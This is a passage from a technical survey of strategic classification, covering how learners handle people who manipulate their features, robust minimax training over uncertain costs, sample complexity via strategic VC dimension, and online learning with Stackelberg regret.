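Let a linear classifier accept x when β·x + b is at least 0, and let Σ be the cost matrix. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld allow any cost that depends on a norm of the change, weighted by Σ. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes one of these norms, the Mahalanobis distance √((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x)), as the usual model of manipulation cost. If u* is the greatest such distance that a person would move to be accepted, the most he can add to his score is

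u* · ‖β‖_*, where ‖β‖_* = √(βᵀ Σ⁻¹ β)

The *dual norm* of the weights, ‖β‖_*, is large when the classifier relies on features that people can change at low cost. For example, with weights of (3, 4), a cost matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and u* = 1, people can add √(9 + 16) = 5 to their scores. If the second diagonal entry falls to 1/4, they can add √(9 + 16 × 4), or about 8.5.

A learner who knows this amount can cancel it by raising the threshold by the same amount, but one who guesses Σ wrongly raises the threshold too much or too little. Because the formula contains the inverse of Σ, an absolute error of a given size matters most when it is in the lowest costs.

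### Less contrived data

To see how much a wrong guess costs on ordinary data, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider two equally common classes with Gaussian distributions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let m be the length of μ, and let e be the mistake in the predicted shift, converted into a distance:

e = u* · |‖μ‖_* under the guess − ‖μ‖_* under the true cost| / m

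With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the wrong guess adds this much error:

Φ(m/σ) − ½ [Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

If m is 2σ, a learner with the right cost has an error rate of 2.3%. A mistake of 0.1σ adds only 0.05 percentage points, because fewer errors on one class almost offset the extra errors on the other. A mistake of σ adds 5.7 points, and one of 2σ adds 22.7.

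When there are many features, a small mistake about costs can lead to a large mistake about the shift. Suppose m stays at 1, each of d features has a variance of 1/d, and μ is spread evenly over them. Feature k has a diagonal entry of 1/k², so later features cost less to change, and the learner underestimates every entry by 10%. With u* = 1, the added error is 0.8 points for 10 features, 21 points for 30 and 50 points for 100. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot similar curves for several patterns of cost.

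These are cases of extreme gaming. With 100 features, people can move 58 units towards acceptance, but the centres of the two classes are only 2 units apart. A 5% error in predicting such a move is larger than the gap between the classes. Where people can move only a fraction of that gap, the same 10% mistake does little damage.

### A loss function that includes the response

To train a classifier, the learner needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights. The ordinary hinge loss is max{0, 1 − y · score}, where y is 1 for a qualified person and −1 for an unqualified one. The *strategic hinge loss* first adds the largest possible shift to everyone's score:

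max{0, 1 − y(β·x + b + u*‖β‖_*)}

Most people don't move that far, but the shifted score is at least 0 for those who end up accepted and below 0 for the rest. The loss is therefore at least 1 for every wrong decision, so its average is never lower than the strategic risk. With weights of (3, 4) and unit costs, an unqualified person with a score of −7 has a shifted score of −2 and a loss of 0. When the second entry of the cost matrix falls to 1/4, his shifted score rises to about 1.5, so he is accepted and the loss is about 2.5.

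Levanon and Rosenfeld introduced this loss in 2022 for ordinary distance. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld extend it to other costs and repair an error in the earlier proof of how well it generalises. They also deal with the fact that it isn't convex, which could leave training stuck at a poor solution. The trouble comes from qualified people, whose loss falls as larger weights let them climb further. The remedy is to add a penalty of λu*‖β‖_*, with λ at least as large as the share of qualified people. If λ equals that share, each qualified person contributes

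max{0, 1 − β·x − b − u*‖β‖_*} + u*‖β‖_* = max{u*‖β‖_*, 1 − β·x − b}

The right side is the larger of two convex functions, so it is convex. A penalty on the ordinary length of β would have to be stronger when some features are cheap to change. If the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 1/4, for instance, its coefficient must be at least twice the share of qualified people. (This follows the appendix, since the main text prints a different constant.)

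### Training against the worst cost

The learner now looks for

min over β and b of max over costs in the set of (average strategic hinge loss + λu*‖β‖_*)

The set gives each feature a lowest and a highest possible entry in the cost matrix. If the whole training set fits in memory, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's first algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Find the lowest and highest values that ‖β‖_* can take within the set.
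3. Move from the lowest to the highest, updating the average loss wherever some person's loss starts or stops changing. Keep the cost with the highest loss.
4. Hold that cost fixed, calculate the slope of the penalised loss, and take a small step downhill.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, T times in all, and return the weights that had the lowest worst-case loss.

By Danskin's theorem, the slope of a maximum over several functions is the slope of whichever function is currently largest, so step 4 can hold the cost fixed.

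Step 3 can be reduced to checking two cost functions: the one that makes every feature as easy to change as the set allows, and the one that makes every feature as hard to change as the set allows. Each person's loss is a convex function of ‖β‖_*, so the average loss is also convex. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends, so one of these two cost functions is always the worst.

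The second algorithm is for data that arrive in small batches:

1. List costs in even steps of Σ⁻¹ from the most expensive to the cheapest, changing all features together, and give each cost the same weight.
2. For each batch, calculate the loss under every cost on the list. Multiply each cost's weight by an exponential of its loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Move β downhill on the weighted average of the losses.
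4. After T batches, return the average of all the β's.

This list grows roughly in proportion to T, whereas an ordinary grid of costs would grow exponentially with the number of features. The convexity argument implies that the two ends of the list would be enough.

In both algorithms, the gap to the best achievable worst-case loss after T steps shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors in the second, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. For Mahalanobis costs, this rate doesn't depend on the number of features.

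### A bound for all costs at once

A low worst-case loss on the training data must still carry over to new people. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted classifier and every cost in the set satisfy

strategic risk ≤ average strategic hinge loss on n examples + (B(4X + u*) + 3√ln(1/δ)) / √n

Here X is the length of the longest feature vector, and B limits both the length of β and its dual norm under every cost in the set. If B = 5, X = u* = 1 and the confidence level is 95%, the last term is 0.30 with 10,000 training examples. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 365,000 examples.

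Because the bound holds for all costs in the set at once, the learner can plug in the highest loss that any of them produces, without knowing which cost is true. It can do this for any linear classifier within these limits, including one that someone else trained without considering gaming.

The bound is useful only if training finds a classifier with a low hinge loss, and the added penalty can prevent that. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified and have a single feature equal to 1, the other half are unqualified and have −1, and everyone can move 3 units. A threshold of 3 separates the groups perfectly, since the qualified can reach 4 and the unqualified only 2. The score x − 3 has a strategic hinge loss of 0 but a penalty of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A classifier that ignores the feature has a loss of 1 and no penalty, so its total is lower. In this example, training produces a classifier that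 ignores the feature whenever people can move more than 2 units, the distance between the groups, even if the learner knows the cost exactly.

### The price of a larger set

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's paper contains no experiments, but Levanon and Rosenfeld had already tried a minimax objective on artificial data. The data had two groups with centres 1.2 units apart, and cost was a multiple of squared distance. The true multiple was 0.5, the learner's estimate was 2, and the uncertainty set ran from 0.3 to 3.7. Training on the estimate gave 74% accuracy, minimax training gave 91%, and training on the true cost gave close to 100%.

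The 91% is the accuracy at one cost inside the set, not the worst over the set. Acceptance was worth 2, so people who best-respond exactly would move up to 2 units at the true cost, but this maximum ranges from 0.7 to 2.6 units across the set. No threshold suits both extremes when the centres are only 1.2 units apart. By a rough calculation, the highest accuracy any linear classifier could guarantee over this set is about 58%. The minimax classifier did much better because the true cost was well inside the set.

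In the lending example, the best threshold is 5 plus the midpoint of the possible reaches. Each point of width in the set of reaches adds 5 percentage points to the worst error.

| Possible reach of applicants | Minimax threshold | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 7 | 0% |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 7 | 1% |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 10% |
| 0 to 4 | 7 | 20% |

Uncertainty about costs hurts the lender badly here because the lender relies on good applicants to climb. In the first spam example, where legitimate senders never react, a threshold of 5 is among the best choices whatever the spammers' reach. A provider that doesn't know that reach therefore does as well by choosing 5 as it would if it knew, although it can't predict how large its error will be.

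The worst error in the table is also calculated as if everyone had the same cost function. Suppose instead that reach varies from 1 to 3 points and is greater among people who would default. At a threshold of 7, good applicants with a reach of 1 are refused if they started between 5 and 6, and defaulters with a reach of 3 get in if they started between 4 and 5. The error is 20%, twice the worst error in the table, although every applicant's cost function is in the set. If cost functions vary independently of features and labels, the error is an average of the errors for the individual cost functions, so it can't exceed the worst of them.

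Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld acknowledge that they prove no guarantee if the true cost lies outside the set. They conjecture that the guarantee weakens gradually as the true cost moves away from the set, provided that the data are smooth enough. This happens in the lending example, where a lender who prepares for reaches of 1 to 3 has an error of 20% if the true reach is 4. On the tightly packed data of Theorem 3.1, the error can be very large even if the true cost is only slightly outside the set.

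For a given classifier, the cost matrix matters only through how far it lets people shift their scores. The true cost matrix therefore need not be in the set, as long as some cost in the set allows the same shift. Before deployment, the learner can ask whether people could raise their scores under this classifier by more or less than the set allows, which is a more concrete question than what the cost matrix is. The guarantee also requires that people respond rationally and that costs depend on a norm, which excludes Hardt and colleagues' separable costs because they make some moves free in one direction.

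### A different kind of distributional robustness

Minimax training over costs is a form of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises a model's worst-case loss over a set of data distributions. In the usual version, the set contains every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data and does not depend on the model. Here the set contains one distribution for each cost function, the data after people best-respond to the classifier under that cost, so the set changes with the classifier.

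Building the set from costs makes it more relevant to gaming. Many statistical distances only allow reweighting the cases in the training data, so they can't represent applicants clustering at a threshold where the data had none. A set built from costs includes such clusters and excludes changes that no applicant would want to make, such as lowering his own score. However, it doesn't protect against changes with other causes. If a recession makes people with a score of 6 default, the loss can exceed the worst case in the set even though the learner described everyone's costs correctly.

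### When today's classifier changes tomorrow's costs

In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) let the uncertainty set depend on what the learner deploys, unlike the models discussed so far. Their main example is college admissions. When colleges stopped requiring standardised tests, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

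In their model, a college knows this year's cost matrix Σ₀ and chooses weights β. Next year's costs depend on a vector ω, and the college knows only that ω satisfies

Fω ≤ h + Gβ, with no entry of ω below 0

The vector h sets a baseline, G describes how this year's weights loosen or tighten the limits, and F links the features to each other. In the main experiments, next year's cost-matrix entry for feature i is this year's entry divided by ωᵢ², so a larger ωᵢ means cheaper manipulation. The college sees next year's costs before it chooses next year's weights β′. Its problem this year is

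min over β of [loss this year under Σ₀ + max over permitted ω of (min over β′ of loss next year)]

Alhanouti and colleagues simulated 10,000 applicants with test scores and numbers of activities drawn from published statistics. They compared a college that anticipates its effect on costs with a baseline college that considers only the current year. Both trained new classifiers in the second year, after learning the costs. A second experiment added eight artificial features. The table gives the average number of errors per 100 applicants.

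| Features | College | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Baseline | 25.9 | 23.7 | 49.7 |
| 2 | Anticipating | 26.8 | 7.4 | 34.2 |
| 10 | Baseline | 26.4 | 25.5 | 51.9 |
| 10 | Anticipating | 38.3 | 4.4 | 42.7 |

With two features, anticipation also reduced the two-year total of unqualified applicants who manipulated from 41 to 16, but it raised the total of qualified applicants who did so from 11 to 24, almost all of them in the first year. With ten features, anticipation improved later results but caused 12 extra errors per 100 applicants in the first year.

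The size of the second-year gain is hard to interpret. A college that knows the costs of gaming and can move its threshold freely can cancel the effect of gaming, however low those costs are. The baseline's 23.7 errors must therefore come partly from the limits of the classifiers or their training. The classifier as written has no constant term, so the college may not have been able to raise its threshold freely. The second-year training also used the dual-norm penalty, which grows as manipulation costs fall. In the first year, neither college did better than one that rejects everyone, which would misclassify the roughly one quarter of applicants who qualify.

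The model of future costs also has a weakness. With the paper's values for F, h and G and weights of 0.85 and 0.15, next year's cost-matrix entry for test scores could fall to 22% of its present value. If the college halves both weights, the entry can fall only to 56%. But halving all the weights in a rule that accepts when β·x ≥ 0 doesn't change any decisions, so applicants and tutors would have no reason to behave differently. Unless the college fixes the overall size of its weights, it can raise the modelled cost of future gaming without affecting the gaming itself. The experiments drew next year's costs from this model, so they can't test whether real costs would follow it.

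### What the approximations change

The three nested levels of the college's problem are too hard to solve directly, so Alhanouti and colleagues replace them with linear ones. They begin by replacing the dual norm with an upper limit, which for Mahalanobis costs is

√d · (largest row sum of absolute values in Σ^(−1/2)) · (largest absolute weight)

With weights of (3, 4) and diagonal entries of 1 and 1/4, this gives 11.3 instead of 8.5. The college then overestimates how much every applicant can raise their score. Alhanouti and colleagues point out that the overestimate is cautious about unqualified applicants but understates the loss on qualified ones. The approximate loss is therefore not an upper limit on the true loss.

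The new expression still multiplies two unknowns, one for the costs and one for the weights. A *McCormick envelope* replaces the product with a variable z and linear limits on z, calculated from the largest value each unknown can take. If those largest values are 0.5 and 1, and the unknowns are 0.25 and 0.5, the product is 0.125 but z can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The program picks the z that gives the lowest second-year loss, so its "worst case" can be too optimistic.

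An iterative method then solves the linear problem. Each round, it solves a master problem to get weights for this year, solves a subproblem to find the worst ω for those weights, and adds that case to the master problem. It stops when the upper and lower limits on the total loss meet. In a two-feature test, this took about 12 seconds, compared with 4.9 hours for a brute-force search of the original problem. The total loss was 24.5% above the optimum on average, and between 8% and 44% above it depending on the limits chosen for the envelope. Using the exact loss for the first year reduced the average gap to 10.75% and took about 15 seconds. When Alhanouti and colleagues also removed the envelope and kept only the simplified dual norm in the second year, the gap fell to 0.2%, but the search took 3.1 hours.

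## How much data and how many deployments learning takes

Even a learner that knows every cost function has to choose its classifier from a limited number of cases. A classifier can fit those cases well just because the learner had so many others to choose from. The *VC dimension* of a class of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this freedom. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the class produces those labels, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds on a score shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and refuses the higher. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, and that of linear classifiers with d features is d + 1. For a class with VC dimension V, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the lowest error rate in the class,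 with probability 1 − δ, is proportional to

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Learning theorists call such a guarantee *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ε replaces ε², apart from a logarithmic factor for some methods. If V is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution of cases.

### What responses do to a class of classifiers

When people respond to a classifier h, it accepts those already at an accepted point and those who find it worthwhile to move to one. Let h′ be the classifier that accepts exactly these people at their original features. The strategic risk of h equals the ordinary risk of h′, so a learner with unmodified training cases can treat the problem as ordinary learning over the *induced class*, the set of h′ for every available h. In the lending example, where applicants climb up to 2 points, a threshold of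 t induces the threshold t − 2. The induced class still consists of thresholds, so learning needs no more examples than it would if applicants didn't respond.

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, prove that the formula above holds with the VC dimension of the induced class in place of V, and that no method can reduce the number of examples needed by more than a constant factor. They also show why the learner has to count the errors of h′ rather than those of h. Suppose half of the population is unqualified and starts at point A, and the other half is qualified and starts at B. People at A can pretend to be at B, and people at B can pretend to be at C, but people at A cannot pretend to be at C. Ordinary training produces a classifier that accepts B and rejects A. This classifier fits the sample perfectly, but it accepts everyone once people at A pretend to be at B,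 so its error rate is 50% however many examples it was trained on. A classifier that accepts only C would make no errors.

Training data often contains features that people have already changed in response to an earlier classifier. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, point out that a learner can collect original features by accepting everyone for a while, since nobody then has a reason to change theirs. A lender that did this would lose money on loans to applicants it would otherwise have rejected.

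### Where learnability carries over

Sundaram and colleagues call the VC dimension of the induced class the *strategic VC dimension*. Their training data also include each person's gain from acceptance, r. For linear classifiers with d features and the same norm-based cost function for everyone, the strategic VC dimension is d + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. If changing one feature has zero cost, it falls to d, because that feature no longer helps distinguish people.

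With separable costs, the strategic VC dimension of any class of classifiers is at most 2, provided that nobody is indifferent to the decision. When everybody values acceptance equally, as in Hardt and colleagues' model, the induced class contains only thresholds on c₁, so its dimension is at most 1. Letting people value the decision differently adds at most 1 to the dimension.

The guarantee for linear classifiers fails if every person can have a different cost function. Sundaram and colleagues place n people at almost the same point in a plane and assign each of the 2ⁿ possible groups of them its own direction on a circle. Each person can move anywhere inside a polygon whose corners are the directions of the groups that include them. A line that cuts off a single corner then accepts exactly the members of that group. Since this works for any n, the strategic VC dimension is infinite even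 with only two features.

A short list of types causes no such trouble. Suppose the learner knows K norm-based cost functions. It can apply the PAC bound to each of them with a failure probability of δ/K, and all K bounds then hold together with probability 1 − δ. The only change to the formula is that log(1/δ) becomes log(K/δ). With 10 features, 20 types and δ = 0.05, the sum in the numerator rises from about 14 to 17. (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's bound covers a continuous set of costs at once.)

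These bounds describe the error if the whole population had a given cost function. If types also differ in their features and labels, the learner needs training cases that record the type. If a type makes up 1% of cases, the learner then needs about 100 times as many cases in total as it would if every case were of that type. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) uses the strategic VC dimension in this kind of setting, where groups have different but known cost functions.

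### Counting the points within reach

For arbitrary classes, Cohen and colleagues represent the possible moves by arrows in a graph, the *manipulation graph*. If no point has more than k outgoing arrows, the strategic VC dimension is at most of order V log(kV). To see why, take n people. The decisions about them depend only on how h labels their own points and the points they can reach, at most n(k + 1) in all. A class with VC dimension V can label m points in only about m^V ways. Shattering the n people takes 2ⁿ different outcomes, so

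2ⁿ ≤ (n(k + 1))^V, approximately

For V = 1 and k = 1,000, n can be at most 13. The learner may need up to about 13 times as many examples as it would if people did not respond, even though each person has 1,000 possible moves.

Some classes need the extra factor of log k. The smallest useful version of Cohen and colleagues' construction has two people, who can each move to four private points numbered 1 to 4. It also has four classifiers, and classifier j can accept only the two points numbered j. Classifier 1 accepts neither, classifier 2 accepts only the first person's, classifier 3 accepts only the second person's, and classifier 4 accepts both. No two classifiers accept the same point, so the class can't shatter any pair of points. But after people respond, the four classifiers produce all four possible combinations of decisions about the two people.

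Transitivity, another property of the graph, can make the sample size independent of the class. Zhang and Conitzer describe a bank that selects customers by their savings, where customers can hide money but can't invent it. A rule that gives nobody a reason to hide money must accept every balance above any balance it accepts, so only thresholds qualify, however many rules the bank considers. The bank can do as well with these rules as with any others because the possible lies are transitive. A customer who can pretend to have €500, and from there €200, can also claim €200 directly. A fixed reach isn't transitive, since two moves of 2 points lead farther than one.

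### A simple class that becomes unlearnable

With continuous features, people can reach infinitely many points, so a bound that depends on k gives no guarantee. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) prove that PAC learnability can fail in this setting. They construct a class on the real line with VC dimension 1 whose induced class has infinite VC dimension, even though everyone can move at most the same distance r in either direction.

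A finite version shows how they do it. For each subset S of the numbers 1 to n, one classifier accepts only the points i + x_S for the numbers i in S, where x_S has a 1 in the decimal places listed in S and a 0 elsewhere. For n = 2, the classifiers are:

| Subset S | x_S | Accepted points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| {1} | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| {2} | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| {1, 2} | 0.11 | 1.11 and 2.11 |

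The decimals ensure that no two classifiers accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If one person is at 1⅓ and another at 2⅓, and each can move up to ⅓, the first can reach every point from 1 to 1⅔, including 1.1 and 1.11, and the second can reach 2.01 and 2.11. Each classifier therefore admits exactly the people in its subset, so the class shatters both people. The same happens with n people, and the full construction handles every n and every r in a single class.

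Nobody would deploy a classifier that accepts isolated points with a code in their decimal places. Filmus and colleagues restore learnability with a condition that excludes such codes. A fixed formula with p adjustable real numbers must define the classifiers, and another fixed formula must define who can reach which point. Both may use addition, multiplication, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, as well as "there exists" and "for all". Linear rules, polynomial rules, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions all qualify, as do the usual distances. If some available classifier makes no errors after people respond, the number of examples needed is then at most proportional to

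(p · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K) / ε

The constant K depends on the two formulas, and the proof doesn't give its value. For formulas without exponentials or quantifiers, Filmus and colleagues give an explicit VC dimension bound of order p² · d · log D, where d is the number of features and D measures the length and degree of the formulas.

The proof works because h′ accepts x if there exists a point within reach that h accepts, so responses only add a "there exists" to the definition. The condition also allows people to have different reach, as long as a formula determines it from their features. In one of the paper's examples, a person's second feature measures his resources and sets how far he can move. But in Sundaram and colleagues' construction, no single formula links features to costs for every n, so the number of possible outcomes has no limit.

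A large enough sample doesn't guarantee that the learner can find a good classifier in a reasonable time. Sundaram and colleagues study the case where some linear classifier makes no errors after people respond strategically, and everyone has the same norm-based cost of changing their features. A learner can find such a classifier quickly if every unqualified person values acceptance at least as much as every qualified person does, for example when everyone values it equally. If these values can be arbitrary, minimising errors on the sample after people respond is NP-hard, though other ways of learning might still be fast.

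### Finding out who can move where

Cohen and colleagues also consider a learner that doesn't know the manipulation graph but has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. The learner sees each training person's original features x, then deploys a classifier that accepts every point except x. The person has to move to be accepted, and so reveals one of the points he can reach, which they assume he picks at random. After many trials, the learner looks for a graph and a classifier that together are consistent with all the moves and labels. If several pairs are, it chooses the pair whose graph has the fewest arrows from the observed points x, because a graph with arrows everywhere would be consistent with any move.

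If a perfect classifier exists, the number of people needed is of order

(V log k + k log G) / ε

where G is the number of candidate graphs, again ignoring some logarithmic factors. Squaring the length of the list only doubles the second term. If none of the candidates is right, the guarantee is weaker, and the learner's error can be up to about k times that of the best pair of graph and classifier. The method also requires an operator who can give each applicant his own temporary rule, which suits a laboratory study better than a bank.

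### What a deployment reveals

A learner that can't run such trials has to learn from ordinary use. In each round, it publishes a classifier, a person arrives and responds, and the learner sees the features he presents and then the correct label. It usually doesn't see his original features or what he would have done under another classifier.

Hutton and colleagues list what the learner can work out when it knows the graph. A person the classifier rejects can't have moved, since people move only to be accepted. If the graph's arrows run in both directions, a person whose reported point and all its neighbours are accepted hasn't moved either. In these cases, the learner can calculate what every other classifier would have decided. But a person just inside the edge of the accepted region may have come from any point with an arrow to theirs.

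All the results below assume that the learner finds out the correct label even after a refusal. Someone can open a blocked email and check whether it was spam, but a lender rarely discovers whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Why ordinary regret misleads

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed classifier on the data the learner received. Unlike Stackelberg regret, it does not recompute people's responses to each classifier. In the earlier examples, the two measures can disagree in both directions. The lender's applicants raise their scores by up to 2 points, and the spammers lower theirs by up to 2. The table gives expected errors over 1,000 cases.

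| Threshold in every round | Errors made | Best alternative on the data received | Best alternative with new responses | Ordinary regret | Stackelberg regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Spam filter, 5 | 200 | About 0 | 200 | About 200 | 0 |

Judging by the lender's records, no threshold would have done better than 6, but 7 would have made no errors if the lender had used it. Going by the spam filter's records, a threshold just below 5 would have caught nearly all the spam, but spammers would have responded to that threshold too. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that, in the worst case, when a learner keeps either kind of regret low, the other can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

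### Linear classifiers, one arrival at a time

In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) assume that only people with a negative label respond to the classifier, as spammers do, and that they maximize their score minus the cost of responding. Each may have a different cost function, which the learner doesn't know, and an adversary may choose the whole sequence of people in advance. The learner uses the logistic or hinge loss, both of which are convex in the score.

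The main step is to show that the loss stays convex in the weights β once people respond. With a quadratic cost, a spammer who starts at x achieves the score

β·x + βᵀC⁻¹β

This is a convex function of β. The learner's loss on spam is convex in the score and rises with it, so the loss is also convex in β. If legitimate senders also responded, the second term would lower the learner's loss on them, and the loss might not be convex. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss is also convex for any cost that depends only on the change, is convex and positive, and grows in proportion to the distance moved raised to a power greater than 1.

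The learner still doesn't know C, so for spam it observes only the loss of the weights it deployed, not how that loss would change with other weights. It can estimate the slope by perturbing the weights slightly, as Zrnic and colleagues do, and the standard bound again grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds. For legitimate mail, the learner can calculate the slope directly, and the standard bound grows as √T. Dong and colleagues' bound lies between the two, depending on the share of arrivals that respond. Ignoring constants, the two standard bounds at T = 10,000 are 1,000 for spam and 100 for legitimate mail.

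This guarantee allows a different cost function in every round, although such freedom makes the strategic VC dimension infinite. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues bound a convex loss rather than the error rate and assume that people care about their exact score. An applicant who cares only about acceptance may respond to a tiny change in β by moving a long way or not at all.

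Chen and colleagues study people who want acceptance and can change their features within a known radius, which makes the loss nonconvex. Their upper and lower bounds on Stackelberg regret nearly match, but both depend on which people arrive. According to Hutton and colleagues, the bound worsens as the smallest region of classifiers that the arrivals distinguish shrinks, and in bad cases it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

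A well-known simple algorithm can fail outright in this setting. The Perceptron accepts a score x if wx + b is at least 0. After a wrongful refusal it adds (x, 1) to (w, b), and after a wrongful acceptance it subtracts (x, 1). Suppose that defaulters have a score of 0, repayers have a score of 1, and everyone can climb up to 1 point. A threshold of 1.5 makes no mistakes. But suppose the algorithm has reached w = 1 and b = −1, a threshold of 1:

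1. A defaulter climbs to 1 and gets a loan. The algorithm subtracts (1, 1), which gives w = 0 and b = −2, and now refuses everyone.
2. A repayer with a score of 1 is out of luck. The algorithm adds (1, 1) and returns to a threshold of 1.

If the two kinds of applicant alternate, the learner gets every decision wrong forever. A learner that knows the reach can correct for it by subtracting 1 from the defaulter's observed score before the update. The update then subtracts (0, 1), which gives a threshold of 2, and the learner makes no further mistakes. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi and others, 2021) describes this kind of cycle and gives a corrected algorithm that makes a limited number of mistakes if some linear classifier separates the original data with a margin. The paper also extends the algorithm to unknown manipulation costs.

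### The price of not seeing where people started

The *Littlestone dimension* L is the online counterpart of the VC dimension. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the cases can force on the best deterministic learner when some classifier in the class labels every case correctly. For N thresholds on a score, L is about log₂ N, because the adversary can force a mistake each time it halves the set of thresholds consistent with the labels so far.

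When people do not change their features in response to the classifier, a learner with N candidate classifiers can follow the majority of those that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. Podimata reports that this method, called Halving, can make infinitely many mistakes when people do respond. Suppose there are three or more candidates, each of which accepts a different single point, and a qualified person can move to any of these points. Any one of the candidates would have accepted him, because he would have moved to the point it accepts. But no point is accepted by a majority of the candidates, so the learner rejects everyone. This mistake eliminates no candidate, so the learner repeats it with every such person.

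Cohen and colleagues solve this by accepting a point on a much smaller vote. Their learner runs copies of an ordinary online algorithm, called experts, and accepts a point if experts with more than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the total weight would accept it. The two kinds of mistake lead to different updates:

- After a wrongful acceptance at point v, the learner tells all experts that accepted v that it deserves refusal, and halves their weight.
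- After a wrongful refusal of someone at x, the right classifier must accept x or one of its neighbours, but the learner doesn't know which. It replaces each expert that refused all of them with several copies, one for each of these points, and tells each copy to accept its point. The copies share half of the old weight.

The learner makes at most on the order of L · k mistakes, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no deterministic learner can do much better in general. If the learner sees each person's original features before it chooses the classifier, the bound falls to the order of L · log k. For L = 5 and k = 1,000, L · k is 5,000 and L · log k is about 50. A college that has already seen its applicants' earlier grades can therefore guarantee far fewer mistakes than one that sees only the final application.

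Hutton and colleagues ask how much randomness helps, in a model where people see the drawn classifier before they respond. Suppose again that one of the N candidates is perfect. In each round, their learner accepts everyone with a small probability q, and otherwise draws a candidate at random from those not yet eliminated. If a share s of the remaining candidates would get this person wrong, a random draw makes a mistake with probability s, while accepting everyone reveals his original features and eliminates that share. A person who would cause many mistakes therefore also teaches the learner a lot. The expected number of mistakes is at most

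q · T + ((1 − q)/q) · ln N

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the best q is about 2.6%, which gives at most about 520 mistakes. About 260 of these come from rounds in which the learner accepts everyone, because the bound includes every such round as a mistake. Trying each candidate until it fails could lead to 999 mistakes, while Halving makes at most 9 when nobody behaves strategically.

Randomness can't remove the difficulty entirely. In Hutton and colleagues' lower bound, each of N candidate classifiers accepts a different one of N points, and an unqualified person can reach every point but one. Only the classifier that accepts the unreachable point is safe, and each failure rules out only the classifier that failed. On some problems of this kind, any learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least on the order of the smaller of N and √T.

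If no candidate is perfect, Hutton and colleagues achieve a Stackelberg regret of order √(T log N), the same rate as when people don't respond to the classifier. The best earlier rate was close to T^(3/4). Their learner improves on it by also learning from every person it refuses, since a refused person hasn't moved. It must sometimes use the classifier that accepts everyone, which is outside its list of candidates. A learner limited to its candidates can't always match this rate.

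All of these results require the learner to know the manipulation graph. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies the case where people differ in what they can change and the learner does not know what each person can change. As Hutton and colleagues note, the number of mistakes may then have to grow in proportion to N. A list of G candidate graphs helps if the learner sees original features before each deployment, and Cohen and colleagues' bound is then of order L · k · log k + log G. If the learner sees them only afterwards, any deterministic learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to G in the worst case.

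### Known types in an unknown order

A learner may know which types exist without knowing their frequencies. If it discovers each opponent's type after the round, it can calculate what any other commitment would have lost. Balcan and others showed in 2015 that this is enough for an average Stackelberg regret that shrinks to zero, even if an opponent chooses the order of the types. They use *Hedge*, an algorithm that weights each of a finite set of strategies and lowers the weights exponentially with the losses. (Roussillon and Loiseau's online detector, whose regret also grows as √T, relies on the same information about attackers.)

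The best fixed commitment in hindsight is the Bayesian Stackelberg commitment for the type frequencies that occurred. A learner with low Stackelberg regret therefore does nearly as well as one that had the right prior from the start. In the earlier population with budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, split 70/30, the learner's average error would approach 6%.

The learner could do better if something observable predicted the type. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a wildlife park whose sensors and cameras help predict what kind of intruder is coming. Harris and others (2024) had already shown that if an opponent chooses both the observations and the types, regret can grow in proportion to T. Balcan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the learner has a class of functions from observations to types, and that one of them is always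 right. They measure regret against someone who knows the type in every round, and who would make no errors in the two-budget example.

A learner can predict the type and play the best strategy against it, but some wrong predictions hardly matter. If the best thresholds against two types are 0.60 and 0.61, the learner loses only 1 percentage point by confusing them. Balcan and colleagues define a *Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension*, which combines how hard the types are to predict with how much the learner loses by playing the wrong strategy. They prove that this dimension determines the lowest regret a learner can guarantee. In some games it is small even though the ordinary Littlestone dimension is infinite, so the learner can play well without learning to predict types reliably.

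### Followers who imitate another type

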